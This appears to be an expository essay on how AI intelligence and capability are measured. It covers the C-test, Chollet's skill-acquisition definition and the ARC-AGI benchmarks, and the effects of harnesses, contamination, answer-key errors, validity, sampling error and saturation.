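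In an older approach, the test-taker only predicts the next items in a sequence, without interacting with an environment. The C-test, from 1998, grades its letter puzzles by Levin complexity, which is the length of a program in bits plus the base-two logarithm of its running time. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a Levin complexity of 30 bits, so a 25-bit program that does the same job in eight steps is better, at 28. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Levin complexity is computable, and it also reflects how long a systematic search would take to find the program. But finding the best program by brute force is slow. According to Legg and Veness, finding a program of 15 symbols required running more than two trillion others.

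In 2026, *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, returned to sequences, asking language models to continue them and to write formulas or programs that generate them. As the sequences grew more complex, the models increasingly reproduced the sequence instead of finding a rule, and newer versions of a model often did worse than older ones. But the models it names include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind those of late 2026. A wrong answer may also be hard to interpret, because the test doesn't rule out rival continuations. For example, a, b, b, c, c could continue with c, if the nth letter appears n times, or with d, if every letter after the first appears twice.

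Hernández-Orallo (2026) makes that criticism in *Artificiality's First Exam*, which presents a new C-test with a language model as the reference machine. An item's difficulty is the lowest total, in bits, for any hint that gets this model to continue the sequence correctly. If the model, having seen the sequence, gives the hint a probability of 1 in 1,024, the hint counts for 10 bits. If the model then writes 512 tokens on the way to its answer, that adds 9 bits, for a total of 19. The odd numbers need no hint. The first letters of the chemical elements (H, H, L, B, B, C) might need the words "chemical elements". This approach treats shared human knowledge as part of the language, so describing a familiar list takes few bits, whereas a description for a minimal machine would have to spell the list out.

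The test can contain items that no current model solves, because its generator starts from the rule and produces the sequence, which is much easier than inferring the rule from the sequence. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine, 51 of 151 generated items passed all the checks. Hernández-Orallo gave these to twelve models, which had to supply the next five terms without a mistake. Fewer models tended to solve the harder items, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success. The correlation was −0.78 when the difficulty measure left out running time and −0.68 when it used only the improbability of the visible part of the sequence, so the more elaborate theory added only modestly to the result. The models' estimated abilities correlated at 0.76 with an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, though this comparison covers only ten of the twelve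 models.

Hernández-Orallo also repeated the analysis with two other reference machines, which gives some evidence on the problem Leike and Hutter raised. According to the fitted curves, the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, falls to one third at 190 bits with Qwen3-14B, at 178 with Phi-4-reasoning and at 283 with the smaller Qwen3-8B. The last figure is an extrapolation, since the hardest item that Qwen3-8B could certify was 190 bits. A score in bits therefore means little unless the reference machine is named. The ranking changed much less. By this criterion, GPT-5.6 Sol came first and Claude Opus 5 second on all three machines, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked below Claude Haiku 4.5 on one and above it on the other two. But all three reference machines are language models trained on human text, and two belong to the same family, so a less similar machine could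 still produce much larger changes.

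## Skill-acquisition efficiency: how fast a system learns something new

Legg and Hutter's measure gives an agent the same score whether it works out how to earn its rewards or starts with the answers built in. François Chollet thought a measure of intelligence should distinguish these cases. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed.

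### Why skill is not enough

The argument starts from two sources of skill at a fixed task, built-in knowledge and data. IBM's engineers built enough chess knowledge into Deep Blue for it to beat the world champion, but neither the machine nor what they learned from building it was much use outside similar board games. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

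Chollet illustrates the extreme case of the second method with an imaginary lookup table that stores game situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored situation. With unlimited recorded play, it could master any video game, but it would get no better at handling anything unlike its records.

Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, presumably with abilities that also help with other things. A chess program's skill may instead reflect its programmers' intelligence. Chollet distinguishes the process of acquiring a skill, which takes intelligence, from the finished program, which may have none. He thinks people confuse the two when they complain that critics stop calling a feat intelligent as soon as a machine manages it.

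These premises support the claim that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. They don't establish that intelligence *is* efficient learning, and Chollet claims only to offer a useful definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it, which seems right.

Chollet also rejects universal intelligence as a goal, because minds, like bodies, are general only within limits. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but not on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. An evaluator should therefore choose a scope, meaning a range of tasks and a weight for each. This choice is subjective but visible, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights depend less visibly on the choice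 of a reference machine.

### The formula

In Chollet's set-up, a system trains on a task and produces a program, which must then handle new situations on its own. The system's intelligence over a scope is

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

where the sum runs over every course of training C that brings the system up to the required skill.

- θ is the required level of skill, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it.
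- Pr(C) is the probability of that course of training. A system that reaches the required skill only half the time gets roughly half the credit.
- P, the priors, is the share of the solution that the system contains before training. The "solution" is the shortest program that performs well enough on the task, and its length in bits is the yardstick for P, E and GD.
- E, the experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. If a slow learner needs to see something again, it counts again.
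- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that is still missing when one combines the untrained system with the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training.

Suppose the solution is 1,000 bits long, θ and ω are both 1, and training always succeeds. One system starts with 200 of the bits and receives another 400 in training, so it has to generalise to supply the other 400. It scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 0.67. A similar system that needs to see everything twice has an E of 0.8 and scores 0.4. If a developer builds in 900 of the bits, at most 100 are left to supply by generalising, so GD is at most 0.1 and the score is at most about 0.11, however well the resulting program performs.

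A system gets no credit for a task with no generalisation difficulty, so it gets none for merely finding the simplest rule that fits the training data. Chollet gives an example in which that rule fails. The training data label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true", and the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. If the correct label for −0.1 is also "true", the rule misclassifies it, while a longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

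Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real system because, like Legg and Hutter's, it relies on uncomputable Kolmogorov complexities. It also requires an average over all possible courses of training. The priors make even rough estimates difficult, since nobody knows how much of a puzzle's solution a language model picked up from its training text. Chollet concedes that measuring priors fully is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, which a person and a language model hardly have.

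### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's practical test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid contains part of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the second grid, the line continues until it hits the obstacle, then bounces off in a new direction. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to choose the size of the matching second grid and fill in every cell. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, though Chollet's original rules allowed three tries.

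The test limits experience by giving only 3.3 example pairs per puzzle on average. It limits the advantage of built-in knowledge by requiring only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which people supposedly have from birth: an understanding that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

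However, the score is the share of puzzles solved, and doesn't include P, E or GD. Chollet listed this omission among the test's weaknesses, and added that nobody had yet established whether scores predict success at anything else. Chollet suggested that a better version would let test-takers ask for more examples and measure how much feedback they needed.

### Three versions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, has since released two more versions. The March 2026 score below comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). The other figures come from the foundation's paper on the third version (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), its competition report (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) and its score table (*Results*).

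| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Grid puzzles | Grid puzzles with more steps of reasoning | Games without instructions |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds per puzzle | 300 seconds per puzzle | A few minutes for most games |
| Human baseline | Two people scored 97% and 98% | At least two untrained people solved each puzzle | Median number of actions per level |
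| An early top score | About 20% (2020) | 24% (2025 competition) | 0.51% (March 2026) |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The 2020 result on ARC-AGI-1 came from a brute-force search through programs assembled from handmade parts. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best competition score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. Then OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, did far better than earlier language models. By November 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reached 98.5%.

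In ARC-AGI-2, cost limits which systems can compete. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a competition budget of $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The 2025 winner scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle, while the grand prize required 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026, led by Yi-Chia Chen at 91.25%. Competing systems have to run offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics chips for twelve hours.

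ARC-AGI-3 is the first version in which efficiency changes the score. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier. To rule out luck, the designers ran random players for up to a million steps and checked that none of them passed any level after the first. They also treated two games as too similar if a single program that solved both was at most half as long as two separate solutions joined together. This comparison of lengths is a rough, practical version of the quantities in Chollet's formula.

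The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline, and 100% means matching or beating that baseline on every level. The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for skill at puzzles. For each level, it is the median number of actions among those who finished, so it leaves out people who gave up and is somewhat harder to match than the typical person's performance.

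### How much credit belongs to the model?

ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months, partly because of better models and partly because of better harnesses (also called scaffolds), which connect a model to its task. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says staff were puzzled by this score because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed.

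OpenAI found that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it wrote to a sixth.

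In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on non-public games using two setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model chooses to write, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserves its reasoning and condenses long conversations. With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

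The adapter gives the model a memory of its own thinking, which every human player had, but no knowledge of the games, so the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models through the same interface, and the choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, while in ARC Prize's table of best scores GPT-6.2 leads by 100% to 97.72%.

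Other harnesses handle more of the task. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by placing it inside a larger agent system, and credited the system's design as well as the model. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and plan with it. They reported 99% on the public games without changing any model's weights. But when a game scored below 80, they ran it again with another model and kept the better result. A test of first contact with a new game shouldn't allow a second try, so their figure isn't comparable with Astra's.

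### Computing power and practice

Chollet's definition lowers a system's score for training on similar puzzles but not for heavy computing, because the formula counts only information. A system that takes a week to solve a puzzle from three examples is rated as intelligent as one that reaches the same answer in a second. Chollet mentions computing, time, energy and risk as optional additions to the formula. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper goes further and says that an intelligent system minimises its use of resources, including computing. However, the benchmark's score counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning or tool use between moves.

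A developer can therefore raise a system's score by letting it think more, but not by allowing it more trial and error. More thinking can also reduce the cost of the whole test. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest reasoning setting and 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning switched off.

Training on similar puzzles lowers a system's intelligence in Chollet's sense, because it adds to the system's priors or experience and leaves less to generalise. In 2019, Chollet expected that nobody could easily generate new ARC puzzles in bulk, but language models can now invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that this happened with the first two versions of ARC, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta,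 the standard ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, which has been public for years, but weak evidence that training on similar puzzles explains its score.

If practice explains much of the scores, the test is mainly at fault. A model that practised on a million puzzles really can solve puzzles, but its score no longer measures how quickly it learns. The Decoder's *the arc benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless ai optimization* similarly argues that newer methods overpowered ARC-AGI-1 as they had other benchmarks.

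The ARC-AGI-3 results are harder to dismiss. In April 2026, its designers wrote that models' reasoning, unlike people's, was tied to what they knew about a field. They expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models could finish. By September, Astra needed about half as many actions as people. ARC Prize acknowledged that its expectation was wrong for the best models, which generally play as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Developers may have trained models on games of this kind too, but the results are evidence against any strong claim that language models cannot learn new rules quickly. They are weaker evidence about open-ended work, because every game has fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove human-level general intelligence, and Faisal reports that it plans a fourth version, about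 inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

Some researchers still use the older ARC puzzles to study learning from little data. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, and argues that the test remains far from solved without language models or large amounts of artificial data. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used a program with no neural network to solve 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. A low computing cost doesn't show that a system learns efficiently, and the program relies on built-in pattern-matchers that Chollet's formula would count as priors.

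### Is efficiency part of capability?

Someone who buys software to read X-rays has little reason to care whether it learned from a thousand images or a million. Chollet agrees that if a known task is the whole aim, performance on that task is the right measure. But how fast a system learns matters a lot if it will face tasks nobody planned for, because a list of its existing skills is a poor guide to how well it will do them.

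If capability means what a system would succeed at under stated conditions, then learning quickly can itself be a capability, such as "can finish an unfamiliar game within 100 actions, without further training". This resolves part of the dispute, but not whether a slow learner should get a lower rating for a skill it has already mastered. It shouldn't if the rating is meant to judge present usefulness or danger, because a model that needed a million examples to learn how to break into computers is no safer than an equally skilled one that needed ten. The difference does matter for predicting what a system could do next month in a field with little data.

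Efficiency also doesn't show how good a system eventually gets. Suppose system A reaches 60% on a task after ten examples and never improves, while system B needs 1,000 examples to reach 60% and 10,000 to reach 99%. A is a hundred times more efficient at reaching 60%, but it never reaches 90%. Chollet therefore recommends comparing efficiency only at a level of skill that both systems can reach. Under that rule, comparing the efficiency of Vakde's 44% model with that of a model that scores 98.5% requires a threshold of 44% or lower.

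Neither the formula nor the games require a skill to last. Frieder's agents save confirmed rules and reusable scripts to files while they play, but nobody trains their weights on the test games. Chollet's formula assumes, for simplicity, that a system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, though Chollet notes that one could extend it to lifelong learning. An employer would probably want that extension, because even a quick learner has to relearn the job each day if it doesn't retain what it learned.

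## What a benchmark score measures

An ARC score leaves out most of what Chollet wanted to measure, and other benchmarks have similar gaps. Suppose a model answers 85% of the questions on a reasoning test correctly, and its developer announces that it can reason. That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The questions are a fair sample of problems that require reasoning.
- The marks reflect success, so right answers earn them and wrong answers don't.
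- The model did not see the answers during training.
- The test conditions were fair to this model and its rivals.
- A model that can answer these questions can also answer others like them.

Each of these has failed for at least one prominent benchmark.

### Choosing the questions

Some benchmarks reuse problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Entrants can't use calculators, so the problem setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. This makes the problems unrepresentative of mathematics as a whole. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that results on these problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models found harder.

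Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. They used a keyword search and a language model to filter 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. Then 29 experts checked the remaining papers and answered 21 questions about each benchmark that qualified.

Benchmark makers defined what they were measuring in 78.2% of cases, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 59% of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. The makers used only convenience samples (data that was easy to get) in 12.3% of cases, and used them for part of the test in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

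These shares are approximate, because when two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences. A contested definition isn't necessarily a bad one, since every definition of reasoning is contested. It becomes a problem when a developer reports a score under one definition and readers assume another.

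### Marks that don't reflect success

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 of its questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The official answer was wrong for 63 of 69 disputed questions, and an answer that the models shared was right in 61 cases. A model that answered every question correctly could therefore lose about 1.2 points. This hardly matters when comparing models that score 60% and 80%, but it is more than the gap between models that score 97% and 98%. There may be more errors, because a search that starts from disputed questions will miss any wrong official answer that the models also gave.

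Errors were far more common in FrontierMath, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final figure as 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

These errors probably capped earlier scores. A perfect model would have scored 67% if a third of the problems gave no credit for a correct answer, and 58% if all 42% did. Epoch's earlier guess that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach relied on the uncorrected problems, so errors in the test probably explain part of the models' apparent limit.

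Automatic checks can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified gives models real faults in open-source software to repair, then runs tests on the repaired program. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that reject working repairs.

Even an accurate grade may cover only part of what makes an answer good. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) had thirty experts grade AI solutions to ten research problems in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, but the experts thought only four of its ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. A benchmark that checked only whether the proofs were correct would not have detected the inadequate citations.

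### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or something close to them. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is the standard example. According to Bean and colleagues, models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble the originals, probably because of contamination.

Contamination can change rankings as well as raise scores. Suppose model A solves 70% of a test's questions and has memorised none of the answers. Model B can solve only 65%, but it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. B gets that 20% from memory and solves 65% of the remaining 80%, so it scores 72% and ranks above A.

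A model can fit a test too closely without having seen any of its answers. Researchers keep the methods that do well on a popular benchmark, and over the years those methods come to suit that benchmark in particular. Branford and Kraft describe a suspicion that some developers go further with SWE-bench and choose training examples that closely resemble its tasks. OpenAI also found that scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the test's software projects a model had seen.

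Keeping the questions private helps only if the developers don't have them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Branford and Kraft add that OpenAI and Epoch kept their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders have to trust that OpenAI kept this promise, though none of this is evidence that it didn't.

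### Test conditions

In 2025, Meta published high benchmark scores for its Llama 4 models. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Each score may have been accurate for the model tested, but the scores misled anyone who thought they all described one model.

Small differences in prompting can unintentionally distort comparisons. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked some of their results against HELM, an earlier set of tests whose prompts, unlike theirs, included worked examples. On ten benchmarks, the two sets of results ranked models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, where models wrote free answers that had to match a label exactly, the average correlation was only 0.25. Only three models were in both datasets,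 so these averages are rough. Desai and colleagues attribute the disagreement to formatting, which has little to do with the abilities the four benchmarks were meant to test. The harness can matter just as much. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### Other questions of the same kind

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of individual questions correctly, but on average they got all four variants right in only 85.8% of groups.

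The gap between these figures is close to what random errors would produce. A model that fails 3% of questions at random will get all four variants right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). A model that had mastered most of the skills completely but lacked a few would tend to get either all four variants right or all four wrong, so its share of perfect groups would be near 97%. The best models never failed a whole group. Their errors were mostly scattered, so a correct answer to one question did not guarantee a correct answer to another in the same group. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception.

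A benchmark score predicts performance on harder questions even less well. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, but 3% on *FrontierMath Erdős*, whose problems were unsolved.

### Tests that should agree and tests that shouldn't

Researchers can also check a benchmark against other tests, as with Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety test. Two tests of the same quality should agree about who has more of it (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). Suppose two reasoning tests put a group of models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.9, but both also correlate at 0.9 with a test of general knowledge. The results then give no reason to call either one a test of reasoning rather than of knowledge.

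Scores on two multiple-choice tests may also correlate because some test-takers are good at the multiple-choice format. Psychologists therefore try to measure several qualities, each with the same set of methods.

Desai and colleagues applied these ideas to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Of the benchmarks, 17 tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety properties such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers excluded four benchmarks with formatting problems and four that barely separated the models, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

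The capability benchmarks ranked models similarly, but the rankings were often as similar between benchmarks with different labels as between those with the same label. For example, a reasoning benchmark might rank models much as a knowledge benchmark did. Only the summarisation rankings were distinct from the rest.

The researchers found the same pattern in individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they tried to predict answers they had held back, first using a single ability score for each AI model and then using a separate score for each benchmark. They measured success by the chance that a correct answer was rated above a wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Separate scores raised this figure by 0.016 when both benchmarks tested reasoning, 0.002 when both tested knowledge, and 0.011 when there was one of each. If reasoning and knowledge were clearly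 different abilities in these tests, separate scores should have helped most with the mixed pairs.

The method can detect a difference when there is one. Some benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and others test whether they refuse harmless ones. A cautious model does well on the first kind and badly on the second. For pairs with one benchmark of each kind, using separate scores raised the figure by 0.062.

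Scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly or not at all, possibly because words like "bias" cover several different things. In one question from the bias benchmark BBQ, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Developers often report BBQ as their only result on bias, yet a new model's higher score may reflect better reasoning rather than less bias.

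Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label did. Benchmarks judged by a language model mostly formed their own cluster, whatever they were supposed to measure.

However, these results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for general ability. Differences between abilities can show up among models that are about equally strong overall. For instance, Lee finds in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra is ahead of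 Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software engineering.

### Sampling error

Even a perfectly valid test has a limited number of questions, so luck affects the score. If a model would answer a proportion p of all such questions correctly, the standard error of its score on n randomly chosen questions is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 5.5 points either way, so the model might answer anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5% of such questions correctly. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

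A difference between two scores is less certain than either score, because both contain error. If one model scores 80% and another 85%, each on its own random set of 200 questions, the margin of error on the difference is 7.4 points, so the five-point lead could easily be luck. Showing that a model at 82% is really better than one at 80% would take about 3,000 questions per model.

Two models are easier to compare when they answer the same questions, because the ones that both get right or both get wrong can be ignored. Suppose the models score 170 and 160 out of 200. If the first alone solved 14 questions and the second alone solved 4, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If the counts were 30 and 20, the scores would be the same, but chance would produce such a split about 20% of the time. Readers can't tell which case applies from published scores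 alone, so a careful comparison needs the results for each question.

The hardest benchmarks tend to be small, since good questions are expensive to write. FrontierMath's top tier has 43 problems, so each is worth more than two percentage points. In First Proof's test, ProofCouncil, a system built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems, while Astra alone solved seven. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, against $36 for Astra. If the ten problems are treated as a random sample, Astra's score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

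These margins of error account only for chance in the choice of questions. A test with faulty answers or memorised questions can give a wrong score with a very small margin of error.

### Saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably, given sampling error, and are approaching the highest level that seems possible on it. They call it stagnated if the top scores are indistinguishable but well below that level. A benchmark can saturate below 100% if its answer key contains errors.

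They calculate a saturation index from the gap between the best model and the fifth best:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of the gap between them. The index is 1 if there is no gap and about 0.02 if the gap is twice its standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers calculated the standard error as if a benchmark with n questions had only √n questions.

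This adjustment can change the index a lot. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a test with 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 88%. With the adjustment, the standard error is 4.2 points and the index is 0.41, which they class as moderate saturation. Without it, the standard error is 0.42 points and the index is practically zero, because a four-point gap on 10,000 questions is almost certainly real.

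Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which counts as high saturation. That count is uncertain. When the researchers recalculated the index using the full number of questions, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although their order changed little. The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near a ceiling, so scores on some of the 29 may have stagnated below one.

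The researchers also looked for features that delay saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the overall trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, though this follows partly from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, but there were only four of them. Benchmarks with expert-curated questions seemed to last longer, although scores on the first version of one example, ARC-AGI, have since reached 98.5%.

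Saturation isn't always a fault. If a benchmark is valid, it may just mean that models can now do the task.

### Where the best-known benchmarks stand

Many benchmarks featured in announcements a year or two ago are no longer much use for comparing leading models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, now classes Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, a collection of very hard academic questions) as a legacy test on its methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, along with MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Its main index uses HLE-Diamond instead. For coding, the index uses Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0 but not SWE-bench. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first on HLE-Diamond and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

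OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 98% score on FrontierMath's top tier. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on the uncorrected version. The Chinese technology site 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the only problem in the tier that no AI system had yet solved, and that Epoch has declared the tier saturated.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Recent leading result |
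|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 43 research-level problems with known answers | 98%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| Humanity's First Exam | 544 easy questions | 96% to 98%, top five models (November 2026) |
| First Proof, third batch | Ten research problems with short human solutions | 9 of 10, ProofCouncil (October 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks on a computer | 72.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
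| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 unsolved problems | 3%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |

GPT-6 Astra's scores on these tests, all from within about a month, ranged from 3% to 98%. A score depends as much on how hard the designers made the questions as on the model, so 85% means very little without the name of the test.

### What a flawed score is good for

A benchmark, like Cronbach and Meehl's block-stacking test, can be useful even if nobody knows what it measures. Many of the faults above distort models' scores more than their ranking. If 63 wrong answers lower every good model's score by about a point, the better model still scores higher. Contamination distorts rankings more because it can help some models much more than others.

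Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models in much the same way, both for models released before October 2024 and for those released later. This makes the benchmarks' labels doubtful, but it also means that a result on one is a good guide to results on the other. The newest models show signs of the same pattern. Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on its tests of physics reasoning and factual accuracy, as well as on HLE-Diamond. Astra leads on a test of scientific research tasks, though, so the order of two closely matched models can depend on the test.

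If one model scores 85% on a sound test of reasoning and another scores 60%, a developer can reasonably predict that the first will do better on most similar tests. This is a more modest claim than "the first model can reason", but it is often enough for choosing between models.

Some of the faults are fixable. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but not beyond repair. Benchmark makers could report margins of error, withhold some questions to check for contamination, and decide in advance when to retire a test. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced an Epoch AI project that audits benchmark quality.

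Incentives are harder to fix. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings and found that commercial competition often leads companies to put record scores ahead of other concerns. A company that wants to claim a record has little reason to publish a margin of error that includes its rival's score.

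## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks saturate, so researchers who track progress over several years have to combine results from many tests. To do that, they need to know how much harder one test is than another. School examiners face much the same problem when pupils sit different papers but need comparable grades.

### Item response theory

Examiners often use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions ("items") together. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. In the simplest model,

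P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

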